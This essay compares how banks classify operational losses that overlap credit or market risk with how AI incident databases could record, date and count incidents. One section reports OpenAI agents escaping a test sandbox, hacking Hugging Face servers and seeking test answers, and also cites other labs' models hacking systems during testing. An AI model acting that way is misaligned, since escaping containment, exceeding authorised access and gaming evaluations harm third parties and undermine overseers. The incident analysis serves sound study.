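Boundary events are losses that belong partly to operational risk and partly to another class, such as credit or market risk. Suppose a borrower forges payslips to get a loan and then stops paying. The bank has lost money to fraud, which is an operational loss, and to a default, which is a credit loss. Similarly, if a trader enters the wrong order just before share prices fall, the mistake is operational, but the bank loses money because the market moved.

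Both descriptions of each loss are correct, so better definitions wouldn't remove this kind of overlap. The bank needs a rule for where to count each loss.

### A forged loan and a mistaken order

Basel II, the Basel Committee's earlier rulebook, counted the forged loan as a credit loss and the mistaken order as an operational one, so that each loss would affect a bank's capital only once.

A bank that models its own credit risk uses past defaults to estimate how often borrowers will fail to pay and how much it will lose when they do. The forged loan is one of those defaults, so it already raises the bank's credit capital. If the bank also entered it in the operational risk calculation, it would hold capital twice for the same loss. Basel II therefore left operational losses out of that calculation if banks had historically kept them in their credit databases.

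Basel II counted losses from typing errors as operational. Market risk capital depends on how far prices might move against the positions a bank holds, and the calculation doesn't use a history of typing errors. If the operational calculation ignored them too, the bank might hold no capital against them.

Suppose a bank buys a million shares at €22 each. The price falls to €20 and the bank decides to sell, but the trader enters an order to buy another million. By the time anyone notices, the price is €17. The bank has lost €5 million on the first million shares and €3 million on the second, or €8 million in total. A correct order would have limited the loss to €2 million. On the most natural reading of the rule, the €2 million is an ordinary market loss and the other €6 million is operational.

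The current rule, in the Basel Committee's *OPE25 Standardised approach*, keeps this division but changes the test for credit. A bank leaves a credit-related operational loss out of its operational loss data if its risk-weighted assets for credit already account for the loss, and includes it otherwise. Operational losses related to market risk still count as operational.

The old test depended partly on each bank's filing habits, while the new one depends on its capital calculation. Neither requires the bank to decide whether the forgery or the borrower's finances contributed more to the loss.

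In its instructions for the 2001 survey, the Basel Committee acknowledged that some losses recorded under credit and market risk would be better classified as operational. It told banks to report these losses even if that meant counting them twice, and to estimate how much of the loss in each part of the grid also appeared elsewhere. The Committee wanted a "clean" database of operational losses to show how large the overlap was before it settled the capital charge.

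### Fraud hidden in credit data

Keeping loan fraud in credit data avoids double counting, but it can mislead managers about why loans are failing. Suppose a bank writes off €40 million of loans in a year, including €8 million lent to borrowers with forged documents. It also loses €4 million to payment fraud. If the forged loans appear only in the credit data, the bank's fraud report shows €4 million, a third of the real total. Managers who see €40 million of bad debts may lend only to people with higher incomes, which does little to stop applicants who falsify their incomes.

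False income claims also distort the credit data. If a borrower who earns €30,000 claims to earn €90,000 and then defaults, the bank records a default by a high earner. With enough of these cases, the bank's credit model will underestimate how well a genuine high income predicts repayment.

Basel II expected banks that modelled their own operational risk to record material losses of this kind in their operational database and flag them separately. Using the flag, the bank in the example would leave the €8 million out of its operational capital calculation but include it in its fraud report, which would then show €12 million.

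In 2014 the EBA proposed going further and moving credit fraud into operational risk capital for banks that used their own models. *Response to consultation on draft Regulatory Technical Standards on assessment methodologies*, a reply to that proposal, objected to treating these frauds as "pure" operational events. It pointed out that many other credit losses also start with an operational failure, such as a mistake in managing collateral, the property a borrower pledges against a loan. This objection is reasonable, because if credit losses are reclassified as operational when fraud caused them, those caused by a lost property deed probably should be too.

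The EBA's newer credit risk flag identifies fewer losses than the old Basel II flag did. The EBA's 2025 draft applies the flag to credit fraud, unenforceable loan contracts and collateral failures, but only where the bank's credit risk-weighted assets don't already account for the loss. If they do account for the €8 million of forged loans, those loans never enter the official loss data and can't be flagged there. Some respondents told the EBA that banks usually include loan fraud in their credit figures, and that removing such cases from the operational data would weaken risk management. A bank can still record and flag these cases in its own database, but a supervisor who searches only the official data won't find them.

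The market risk flag has no such gap, because the losses it marks are already in the operational data. The flag covers order entry errors, failures to close a position as prices move against the bank, and technical faults that cut off access to a market.

### Where AI incidents overlap with other classes

AI incidents have their own boundary cases. One boundary is between a system failing and somebody misusing it. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers causes both an AI incident and a cyber intrusion. A developer's test can harm people outside the test. Sometimes AI is present when something goes wrong but contributes little to the harm. This list is inferred from recent cases, not taken from a published scheme.

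Two entries in the AIID test these boundaries. In one, AI agents did something their developer hadn't intended. In the other, a police officer apparently used a working system for an illegal purpose.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI hadn't released. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never planned to release.

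According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's agents reached the internet from a restricted test environment they were supposed to stay inside. In early July, OpenAI found that they had compromised one of its own systems. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and resumed training, but the agents soon found another way to coordinate and began looking for outside systems that might contain answers to their test.

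The agents' search led them to Hugging Face. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* dates the breach to 11 July and reports that the agents allegedly reached test solutions before Hugging Face detected and contained them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, fully controlled at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems.

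Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. It knew that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose agent it was, and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI didn't realise that its test was connected to the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials, and it announced its role on 21 July. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

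Published descriptions of the Hugging Face breach differ on whether it was an AI failure or human misuse. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes the breach to a malfunction during testing. Four days later, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) referred to both malfunction and "unauthorized use". The monitor classifies events automatically, so the change in wording may not reflect a considered judgement.

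Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, emphasise that OpenAI's researchers ran a security evaluation without enough safeguards. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* emphasises that the agent pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers intended. Both accounts can be true. A failure of the AI and of human oversight would describe the case better than "misuse", because nobody seems to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

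**AI incident and cyber intrusion.** The incident was clearly both, but existing cyber definitions don't fit it perfectly. If the agents had broken into a European bank, its staff would have had trouble deciding whether to apply the EBA's cyber flag, which covers malicious attempts to enter or damage a system. The agents had no permission to enter, but no person seems to have meant any harm, and the definition leaves open whether software can be malicious on its own. The bank could use the flag for other technology risks instead, but its count of cyber-attacks would then omit a break-in that affected dozens of servers.

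**Test accident or deployment incident?** The agents were taking part in a test when they breached Hugging Face's servers, which were outside it. The AIID entry lists OpenAI as the system's developer and deployer, and both companies as harmed. Under operational risk rules, a bank that accidentally sends out real money while testing new payment software has an operational loss, because the definition depends on the loss and not on why the software was running. By the same reasoning, the breach was an incident as soon as the agents affected systems outside the test, and "began in a test" is a useful flag.

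That flag would also apply to the cases Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks, in which their models, too, had hacked real systems during testing before release. A database would have to include test accidents and flag them to show how often they happen.

There is little dispute that AI caused the attack and wasn't just present when it happened. According to Hugging Face, an autonomous agent drove the attack from end to end.

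### The police officer and the licence-plate readers

Incident 1697 in the AI Incident Database (AIID) concerns a former police officer in Costa Mesa, California. According to a prosecutor's statement in the entry, he was having an affair with a woman, contacted her thousands of times over nine months, and used confidential police databases to track her, her romantic partners and his own wife. He reportedly used a system from Flock Safety, according to the entry. The company's cameras read number plates automatically and record where cars have been.

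Lin reports in the Los Angeles Times that the officer pleaded guilty to unauthorised computer access and fraud, to making annoying and repeated phone calls, and to violating a restraining order. A database built from criminal charges could therefore omit the connection with AI. It might also group the officer with outside hackers, although he was a police insider.

There is no sign that the cameras misread anything, so this looks like misuse of a system that worked. In *Incident 246* in the AI Incident Database, by contrast, a plate reader mistook a 7 for a 2 and alerted police to a stolen Oldsmobile. Officers stopped a BMW in a Kansas City suburb, allegedly before anyone could verify the alert. The database lists misreadings and misuse by officers under the same technology. This helps someone studying plate readers, but a single total would combine two problems with different remedies. More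 accurate cameras could prevent the wrongful stop but might make stalking easier.

Calling an incident misuse can also draw attention away from the system's design. A Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found officers misusing plate readers across the country. Langley, of Flock, responded that humans make bad decisions, and that the company can make sure they know they will be held accountable. In a similar case, the OECD's *Milwaukee Police Officer Misuses AI License Plate System for Personal Surveillance* (2026) describes an officer who tracked a romantic partner and the partner's ex more than 170 times. The controls on searches may have been too weak if they allowed that many improper ones. A record that allows only "AI failure" or "human misuse" cannot list weak controls as a contributing cause.

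### How much harm to attribute to AI

The AIID's test is whether the harm would probably have happened without AI, and the result differs for different parts of the Costa Mesa officer's conduct. He could have made the phone calls without AI, but learning where somebody's car had been would have been much harder.

The answer also depends on what would have replaced the AI. Without the plate readers, the officer would still have had other police databases. The AI was essential to the tracking if the plate readers supplied most of what he learned, but nearly incidental if the other databases did. The prosecutor's summary refers to databases in general, so it doesn't show which supplied more.

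More than one cause of the Hugging Face breach passes the test. The breach wouldn't have happened without the agents, and it probably wouldn't have happened with better containment. It is misleading to say that AI caused, for example, 60% of the harm and poor oversight caused 40%, because each was necessary for all of it.

The mistaken order has the same structure. The bank would have avoided the extra €6 million loss if either the trader had not made the error or the price had stayed at €20. The Basel rule counts the whole €6 million as operational instead of dividing it between the error and the market. The EBA's market risk flag would let a European bank record the market's role as well.

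A bank's loan files can also contain fraud that didn't cause the loss. Suppose a borrower exaggerates her income by 5%, repays the loan for six years, and then falls ill and defaults. Her file contains a false document, but it may have had nothing to do with the loss. Staff would find it easier to flag every such loan than to judge the cause, as with floods and climate change, but the total would then overstate the cost of fraud.

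AI incident databases could use two flags for boundary events. One would record any use of an AI system in the events that led to the harm. The other would record whether the harm depended on the AI, with "unclear" as a possible answer. The Hugging Face breach would be a "yes" on both. For the Costa Mesa officer, the first flag would be "yes", going by the AIID's account. The second would be "yes" or "unclear" for the tracking and "no" for the phone calls.

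### One home and several flags

The obvious lesson from banking is to count each event in the total for only one class and flag it for every other class that applies. The four cases might be recorded as follows.

| Case | Home | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Forged loan, already in credit capital | Credit loss | External fraud |
| Mistaken order | Operational loss | Market risk |
| Hugging Face breach | Intrusion into a computer system | AI agent; began in a test; weak oversight |
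| Costa Mesa officer | Unlawful tracking of a person | AI system; misuse by an insider |

The home category for the two AI cases is based on the event rather than the cause, so it stays the same as more facts come in. Hugging Face knew on 16 July that something had broken into its servers, and nothing it learned later changed that. If the category had depended on the cause, the record might have started under criminal attacks and moved to AI malfunctions five days later.

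But neither AI case is recorded primarily under AI. If every AI incident were recorded under a general class such as intrusions, fraud or medical errors, the number of AI incidents would be the number of AI flags, and any incident that someone forgot to flag would be missing from the AI figures. Banks have less of this problem because they keep full records of both credit losses and operational losses.

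Double counting also matters less for AI. A bank that counts a loss twice may have to hold capital for it twice, which costs money. If a cyber database and an AI database both include the Hugging Face breach, nobody pays more, and researchers in both fields can learn from it. Double counting does harm only when somebody adds the two totals. Leaving the breach out of both databases would be worse. An AI database should therefore keep a full record of every case that meets its definition, and use the event's assigned home only when combining its figures with someone else's.

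### When no regulator covers both sides

A bank can apply the credit rule because it holds both sets of records, and its supervisor can check both. The Hugging Face breach had no equivalent authority that could decide where all the others should count it. The OECD's entry of 25 July reports that the FBI became involved. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) reports that Alabama opened an investigation, and its *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) reports that the EU was investigating too. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

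OpenAI and Hugging Face could have classified the incident themselves, but companies in their position have an interest in which category is chosen. A developer might prefer "security incident" to "loss of control of an AI system" because the first makes the developer sound like a victim. A company with weak security might prefer to emphasise how advanced the intruder was.

A law could name a lead authority for overlapping cases, but only within one jurisdiction. The law would also need an agreed definition of an AI incident, and Matias and Zhang argue that no standards for AI incidents exist yet.

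A shared reference number for each event would be easier to introduce. Regulators could use the same numbers across borders and fields, as banks did across business lines in the 2001 survey. Suppose a cyber agency records 500 intrusions in a year, an AI regulator records 200 incidents, and 30 events appear in both lists. The totals add up to 700, but there were only 670 distinct events. Shared numbers would let anyone find the 30 duplicates, and each regulator could keep its own count. An organisation that publishes combined figures, such as the OECD, could then decide where to count each duplicate in its own tables without needing legal power over the regulators.

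An event can go unrecorded because each authority assumes that another has recorded it, and reference numbers don't help with this. The current Basel rule for credit is a better model. A bank may leave a credit-related loss out of its operational data only if its credit calculation already accounts for it. A similar rule could require an AI regulator to record an intrusion unless a cyber agency has confirmed that it already has a record.

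Either arrangement depends on somebody recognising that AI was involved. Hugging Face recognised this within days but couldn't identify the developer. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace agents to the companies that run them, and reporting rules that cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Without better tracing, a company that suffers a similar break-in might report an ordinary intrusion while the developer investigates a failed test, and neither might learn that the two records describe the same event.

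## Counting events and measuring their size

Regulators who share reference numbers must still agree on what counts as one event. Suppose a cashier takes €200 from the till every Friday for a year. The bank could record 52 thefts of €200 or one theft of €10,400. The total loss is the same, but the number of events and their average size each differ by a factor of 52.

### The grouping rules of 2001

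For its May 2001 survey, the Basel Committee told banks to report every event separately unless a grouping rule applied.

| Event type | What counted as one event | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Repeated acts by one employee in the same Level 2 category | The cashier's 52 thefts |
| External fraud | Repeated crimes by one person or group in the same Level 2 category | A gang passes 30 forged cheques |
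| Employment practices; clients, products and business practices | Claims, lawsuits and compensation with the same cause | 600 customers complain about one unsuitable pension |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural hazards within 72 hours, unless the affected areas differ | A storm on Monday and a flood on Wednesday damage the same branch |
| Business disruption and system failures | A series of failures with the same cause | One programming error stops payments three times |
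| Execution, delivery and process management | No grouping rule | Ten typing errors count as ten events |

The 72-hour rule is the easiest to apply because it depends only on dates and locations. But the affected areas had to match exactly. If the flood also reached a second branch that the storm had missed, the bank had to count two events.

The other rules depend on identifying a culprit or a cause, which takes investigation. The Committee made this easier for external fraud. If nobody knew who was behind a series of crimes, banks had to treat those that used the same method as the work of one party.

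The lack of a grouping rule may help explain why execution had more events than any other type in the survey results the Committee published in January 2002.

*Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (Laycock, 2011) set out a more general rule for banks that share loss data through ORX. (The current edition dates from September 2025, according to ORX's *Setting the standards for reporting operational risk losses across the financial sector* (2025).) A bank identifies the "root event", the first event without which none of the related losses would have occurred, and puts all the losses in one record. If a wrong entry in a price list leads to hundreds of mispriced trades, the bank counts one event. Refunds to many customers who make the same allegation also count as one event, whether the customers sue together or separately.

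Human error is an exception. An employee's mistakes over time count as separate events, even though several frauds by the same employee count as one. This is probably because a fraudster follows a plan, while an employee's mistakes may be otherwise unrelated.

This exception could lower a bank's event count when software replaces staff, even if errors increase. No source seems to discuss this effect. Suppose a bank's clerks make 500 unrelated payment errors a year, and the bank replaces the clerks with an AI system that makes one particular error 2,000 times a year. Those errors share a cause, so the count falls from 500 events to one, although the bank now sends four times as many wrong payments. If the system instead made a different mistake each time, as a language model might, the bank could argue for counting one event or 2,000.

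A single event can also produce several records. In one of Laycock's examples, a disease outbreak in Hong Kong costs a bank €1,155,000, mostly for outside consultants who fill in for absent staff. The costs fall on three business lines and the head office, so the bank submits four linked records. Anyone who counts records without checking the links will count the outbreak four times.

The current Basel rules require each bank to set its own policy on grouping losses into events. The choice of policy matters little for capital because the formula uses total losses, although grouping can lift small losses above the minimum size for recording. It matters more when comparing the number of events at two banks.

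### Three dates for one loss

The Basel Committee requires banks to collect three dates for each event. The date of occurrence is when the event happened or began, and the date of discovery is when the bank became aware of it. The date of accounting is when a loss, or money set aside for one, enters the bank's profit and loss account. In an example from Laycock, a thief steals from a bank on 10 November 2003. The bank finds out on 15 December and books the loss on 15 January 2004. ORX would record this as a loss for the first quarter of 2004.

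In *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020) found that banks in ORX's data took more than a year on average to discover losses and recognise them in their accounts. Internal fraud and improper business practices took longer to discover than other events. Recorded losses jumped after the global financial crisis, largely because big banks were only then recognising losses from improper practices that predated it. A supervisor who relied on accounting dates would have seen those problems years late.

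The choice of date can considerably change a bank's loss history. Suppose a bank sells unsuitable pensions in 2015 and discovers the problem in 2019. It sets nothing aside in advance, and pays customers €10 million in 2020, €30 million in 2021 and €20 million in 2022.

| Dating rule | 2015 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of occurrence | €60m | | | | |
| Date of discovery (2001 survey) | | €60m | | | |
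| First accounting date (ORX, 2011) | | | €60m | | |
| Each accounting date (current Basel rules) | | | €10m | €30m | €20m |

The first row is the most useful for studying what caused the problem, but a bank can fill it in only afterwards. The last row is the easiest to check against the accounts.

The AIID gives each incident one main date. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event or, for a long episode, the date harm first occurred. If neither is known, editors may use, in order of preference, the date of a lawsuit or investigation, the date of the first public report of harm, or the publication date of the main source.

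Each source also has its own publication date, so a researcher could estimate how long incidents take to become public. But the fallback dates would distort the estimate. If an editor uses the publication date because nobody knows when the harm began, the gap is zero, even though the harm may have gone unnoticed for years.

Reporting delays also make recent years look better than they were. Suppose 100 AI incidents happen every year, and journalists report 50 of them in the same year, 30 the next year and 20 the year after that. At the end of 2026, a chart by incident date would show 100 incidents for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 50 for 2026. Incidents would seem to have halved in two years. A chart by publication date would correctly show a steady 100 a year, but half of the incidents in the 2026 bar would have happened in earlier years.

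### Incident, report and variant

The AIID separates an incident from the reports about it. A report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, and an incident is the editors' record of what happened. A second article about the same crash counts as another report, and a later lawsuit or recall usually does too.

The numbers of incidents and reports can grow at different rates. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described the database as having more than 300 incidents and 2,000 reports. By the 2024 review by Paeth and colleagues, it had more than 750 incidents and 3,000 reports, an increase of roughly 150% in incidents but only about 50% in reports.

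A database can also receive many reports without recording an incident. By 2022 the AIID had received at least nine reports about facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at checkpoints for Palestinians. Its editors hadn't recorded an incident because they knew of no case in which a system had misidentified someone.

McGregor and colleagues used these checkpoints to illustrate another problem, which is that editors would not have time to write up every misidentification if all of them became public. They proposed the "variant", an incident that involves the same AI system as a known incident, with the same causes and similar harms. Variants are listed under the original incident and need less work from editors. In the proposed numbering scheme, AIID:900.12 would be variant 12 of incident 900. The prefix would let other databases, including national ones, use the same scheme.

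The current guide keeps the idea but lets editors create a new incident instead of a variant if merging the two would hide differences in the people, places or official responses involved. They can also record a campaign and one part of it separately, if each is useful to readers. For example, the AIID has entries for broad Russian disinformation campaigns and a separate one for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. This helps someone looking for the deepfake, but a researcher who adds up all the incidents may count some events twice.

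No rule for counting incidents is agreed across databases. The open problems listed by Sidhu and colleagues include how to decide when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

### One faulty update, counted from 1 to 10,000

Suppose a developer updates its language model, and the new version gives people the wrong deadline for their tax returns. Forty companies have built products on the model. Before the developer fixes the mistake, 10,000 users of those products file late, and each pays a €100 fine.

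| What counts as one event | Count |
|---|---|
| The common cause, as under ORX's rule | 1 |
| Each product that the press has covered so far | 3 |
| Each product that gave the wrong deadline | 40 |
| Each person who paid a fine | 10,000 |

The AIID's definitions allow several of these answers. If the "AI system" is the model, the first case is an incident and the rest could be variants, either 39 of them (one for each other product) or 9,999 (one for each other person). But under the guide, a system can also include interfaces, data and workflows. If that makes each product a separate system, the cases don't meet the definition of a variant, and the database could have 40 incidents.

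The count can also fall as people learn more. If newspapers cover three of the products before anyone knows about the update, editors might reasonably create three incidents, then merge them into one when the developer explains the cause. Editors could avoid some of these merges by provisionally grouping cases that show the same unusual error, just as banks, under the 2001 rule for unidentified criminals, grouped crimes that used the same method.

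All four counts are correct. An engineer who wants to prevent the next faulty update needs the first, a consumer agency needs the last, and the count of 40 shows how far one supplier's mistake can spread. An AI database could store the number of causes, products and people in separate fields. Counts become misleading when the unit changes without notice. If editors counted causes one year and products the next, two identical updates, one in each year, would look like a fortyfold rise in incidents.

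### Why money worked for banks

A bank's total losses stay the same however it groups them into events. The tax fines come to €1 million whether the bank counts them as one event or 10,000. Measuring losses in money also lets banks add up losses from different kinds of events, such as frauds and floods.

The size of a loss still depended on what was included. If fire destroys an old building that the bank has fully written off in its accounts, the book value of the loss is zero. Laycock told banks to use the replacement cost instead. The 2001 survey counted staff overtime after a computer failure as part of the loss, but ORX's 2011 standards did not, so the same failure could be recorded as two different amounts.

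ORX mostly excluded **lost revenue**. If a cash machine breaks down for a weekend, the fees it would have earned are an opportunity cost, and ORX left them out because no customer was committed to paying them. But if the bank waives a fee that a client is contractually obliged to pay, to make up for a mistake, ORX counted that fee as a loss.

**Harm to customers** counts only if it costs the bank money, and sometimes not even then. Under the 2011 standards, interest that a bank overcharged and later refunded was a timing error rather than a loss, because the bank ended up with the correct amount. The customers had still gone without their money, possibly for years. The current Basel rules include large timing errors if they affect more than one accounting period and create a legal risk.

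**Near misses** were excluded too. The first question in the 2001 survey's decision tree was whether the event had hurt the bank's financial results and appeared in its accounts. If not, the regulator didn't count it as an event. ORX also left out mistakes that made money. If a trader buys shares instead of selling them, the error is a loss event only if the price then falls.

### Gross and net loss

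Gross loss is the loss before the bank recovers any of it, and net loss is what remains after recoveries, such as insurance payments. If thieves steal €500,000 and the insurer pays €400,000, the gross loss is €500,000 and the net loss is €100,000. The current Basel capital formula uses net losses, but a bank can subtract a recovery only after it has received the money.

When money comes back quickly, it is less clear how much of it to count as a loss. Suppose a bank overpays two clients by €100,000 in total. One returns €65,000 after two days and the other returns €35,000 after 15 days. ORX let banks subtract anything they recovered within five business days of booking the loss, so the bank could report a gross loss of €35,000 and a recovery of €35,000. On a strict reading of the Basel definition, the gross loss would be €100,000. If both clients had returned the money within five days, ORX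 would have classed the event as a near miss.

Gross loss is a better guide than net loss to how badly something went wrong, because net loss also depends on insurance and on whether the recipients were honest enough to return the money. But net loss is more useful for working out how much capital the bank needs.

AI incident databases could make a similar distinction by having editors rate the harm both before and after the company's response, though none of the main ones seems to. If an automated system wrongly closes a shopkeeper's payment account, the harm is much smaller if the company reopens it the next day than if it stays closed for a year. The AIID already records responses such as refunds and restored accounts. The comparison with bank losses is weaker for harms such as a wrongful arrest, which an apology can't cancel the way a refund can cancel a financial loss.

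### Thirteen kinds of harm

The MIT AI Incident Tracker has no single unit like money. It rates 13 types of harm on five-level scales and keeps the ratings separate. Types such as physical harm, financial loss, and damage to property or infrastructure are fairly concrete, while others, such as harm to democratic norms and "epistemic harm", are harder to observe. Psychological harm and child sexual exploitation are among the three types the tracker's developers added to the original ten.

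This captures much of what a bank's loss data would miss. In the tax example, the tracker could rate the €1 million in fines as a financial loss even if no company paid anybody back. It could also rate a stalking case for privacy and psychological harm without anyone putting a price on either.

But the ratings allow fewer comparisons than amounts in euros do. Mylius explained in 2025 that the levels show relative severity only within one type of harm. A reader can say that one privacy violation was worse than another, but not that a severe privacy violation was as bad as a severe injury.

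Near misses are also a problem. A self-driving bus that narrowly misses a group of children would presumably get a "negligible" rating for physical harm, the same as a chatbot that misquotes a politician. A second rating for the harm that could easily have followed would separate the two, but it would be more speculative, because raters would have to guess how many children the bus might have hit.

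### Harms too spread out to see

The tracker's developers say it doesn't capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. Any scale that rates incidents one at a time has this limit.

Suppose 100,000 women apply for jobs through an AI recruitment tool. A fair tool would give each of them a 10% chance of an interview, but this one gives them 9%, so about 1,000 women miss an interview they should have had. Nobody can identify them, because most applicants would have been turned down anyway. The tool has done considerable harm, but each woman's case looks ordinary, so there may never be an incident to rate.

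Paeth and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar case, in which YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result, without clear harm to any single viewer. They wrote that the AIID chose to include incidents like this. The October 2026 guide seems stricter, because it classifies a statistical disparity as an "issue" rather than an incident if the source doesn't identify particular events. The recruitment tool might therefore not count as an incident until a journalist or a court identified specific decisions.

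Banks' loss data can capture some diffuse harms, provided that somebody makes the bank pay. In one of Laycock's examples, a bank systematically rounds amounts in its own favour, and a later ruling treats this as an abusive practice. Each customer may have lost only a few cents and never noticed. Because the losses have a common cause and a common unit, they add up to one event that may be worth millions. An AI database could borrow the grouping by common cause, treating the recruitment tool's whole period of use as one incident and recording the estimated 1,000 missed interviews. That entry would need a statistical study as its source, whereas most entries rely on reports of particular cases.

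### Should unlike harms become one number?

People who use incident data often need to set priorities. A regulator with ten investigators and 500 incidents has to decide which are the worst, and it can't do that from 13 separate ratings alone. Publishing only the number of incidents weights them all equally, and almost nobody would defend giving a fatal crash the same weight as a false quotation.

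Lawmakers already compare unlike harms. Sidhu and colleagues report that an earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act set its threshold at death or serious injury for 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. Taken literally, this equates one death or serious injury with $10 million in damage. Any law with thresholds for different harms implies an exchange rate like this, though the legislators probably didn't mean to set one.

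One technical argument against a single number is that the tracker's levels are ordered, but the distances between them are undefined. Suppose an analyst scores the five levels from 0 to 4 and adds up the scores across types of harm. An incident that is catastrophic for one type and negligible for the rest scores 4. An incident at the second-lowest level for five types scores 5, so it ranks as worse. If the analyst instead scores the levels 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the first incident scores 1,000 and the second still scores 5. The ratings give no basis for choosing between the two scoring methods.

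The types of harm also overlap. Somebody who sees abusive AI-generated images may suffer psychological harm, and adding up the types could count that suffering twice, once as psychological harm and once as toxic content. When the tracker went from ten types to 13, the totals for some older incidents would have risen even though the incidents had not changed.

A single number is also open to a moral objection, because it depends on a judgement that readers can't see about how much privacy or democracy matters compared with physical safety, and people reasonably disagree about that. Measuring harm in money has the same problem. A €500 loss counts the same for a struggling family as for a large company, though it hurts the family far more. Banks could mostly ignore this because they were measuring their own losses, but an AI database measures harm to other people.

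An AI database should probably publish the separate ratings, along with quantities such as deaths, euros lost and people affected, and leave the weights to its users. A regulator that needs a ranking could publish its own weights and test how much they affect the order. If the same 20 incidents rank highest under several reasonable sets of weights, the regulator can investigate those first without deciding how much weight to give privacy. If the top 20 changes completely, the ranking mostly reflects the weights, and the regulator should say so.

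## Pooled databases: who contributes and what they contain

A single organisation rarely has enough serious events of its own to learn from. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance each year of a major fraud by one of its traders. After ten years, there is an 82% chance that it has never had one, so it probably cannot estimate the cost of such a fraud from its own records. If 79 banks with the same risk combine ten years of records, they can expect to find about 16 cases.

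Banks use three kinds of pooled database, which differ mainly in who supplies the records and who can read them.

| | Supervisors' collections | Members-only consortia | Collections of public reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies records | Banks, at a supervisor's request or by law | Member firms | Editors or software, from news, court papers and official notices |
| Who checks them | The supervisor | The member and the consortium | The editors, if anyone |
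| Who can identify the firm | The supervisor | Ideally nobody who reads the data | Usually every reader |
| Who can read them | Supervisors see single losses, the public sees totals | Members that contribute | The public or paying subscribers |
| What the firm gets in return | Industry figures to compare itself with | Other members' records | Usually nothing |

### Supervisors' collections

The Basel Committee's first survey collected 27,371 losses from 30 banks in 11 countries, covering 1998 to 2000. Supervisors checked the submissions for inconsistencies, corrected errors and converted the amounts into euros, but they couldn't add losses that a bank had never recorded. The Basel Committee reported that only six banks considered their data fully comprehensive. Even three banks that had each submitted 2,000 to 3,000 losses said theirs were incomplete.

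The next exercise covered losses from 2001 at 89 banks in 19 countries. According to the Basel Committee's *The 2002 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2003), supervisors now asked each bank for the threshold it used when recording losses. They also sent spreadsheets with built-in consistency tests to reduce follow-up questions.

In 2004, US regulators collected data on about 1.5 million losses, worth $25.9 billion, from 23 institutions. The Federal Reserve, OCC, OTS and FDIC's *Results of the 2004 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2005) explains that banks could use their own categories and thresholds, which the regulators then had to reconcile. Six institutions recorded nearly every loss, however small, and supplied 96.3% of the losses by number but 21.8% by value. Nine others submitted only losses of $10,000 or more, which made up 1.5% of the total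 by number but 74% by value. The regulators therefore concentrated on the roughly 56,000 losses of at least $10,000. Four institutions accounted for 71% of these, so the industry figures mostly reflect those four.

The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 121 banks in 17 countries, 119 of which supplied loss data. These banks reported 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion. Fewer than 2% of the losses were €20,000 or more, but those losses made up 90% of the total value. Most of the data ended in December 2007 or March 2008, too early to show the effects of the financial crisis.

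Banks took part in the 2004 and 2008 exercises voluntarily, and in return could compare themselves with published industry figures. The supervisors withheld anything that might identify a bank. For example, the US regulators said only that the five largest losses made up between 35% and 65% of the total value, because an exact percentage could have compromised confidentiality.

Some supervisors now make reporting compulsory. Malaysia's central bank requires firms to submit loss event data through its own reporting system, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bank Negara Malaysia issues Policy Document on Operational Risk Reporting* (2026). In the European Union, financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents under DORA in 2025, only 10% of them related to cybersecurity, according to the Romanian site nocash.ro (2026). The EU figures include incidents that cost a firm little or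 no money, some of which a loss database would not contain.

### What changed between the exercises

The most common event types hardly changed, but their shares of the total amount lost did. The figures below cover only losses of at least €10,000 in the first survey and $10,000 in the US exercise.

| | First survey, 1998–2000 | US exercise, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| External fraud, share of events | 37.8% | 39.0% |
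| Execution, delivery and process management, share of events | 38.6% | 35.3% |
| Clients, products and business practices, share of value | 27.8% | 79.8% |

In 2008 execution was again the most common type of loss, followed by external fraud. Clients, products and business practices cost the most overall. At the typical bank, however, execution cost more, so the Basel Committee concluded that a few firms with very large client losses had pushed up that category's total.

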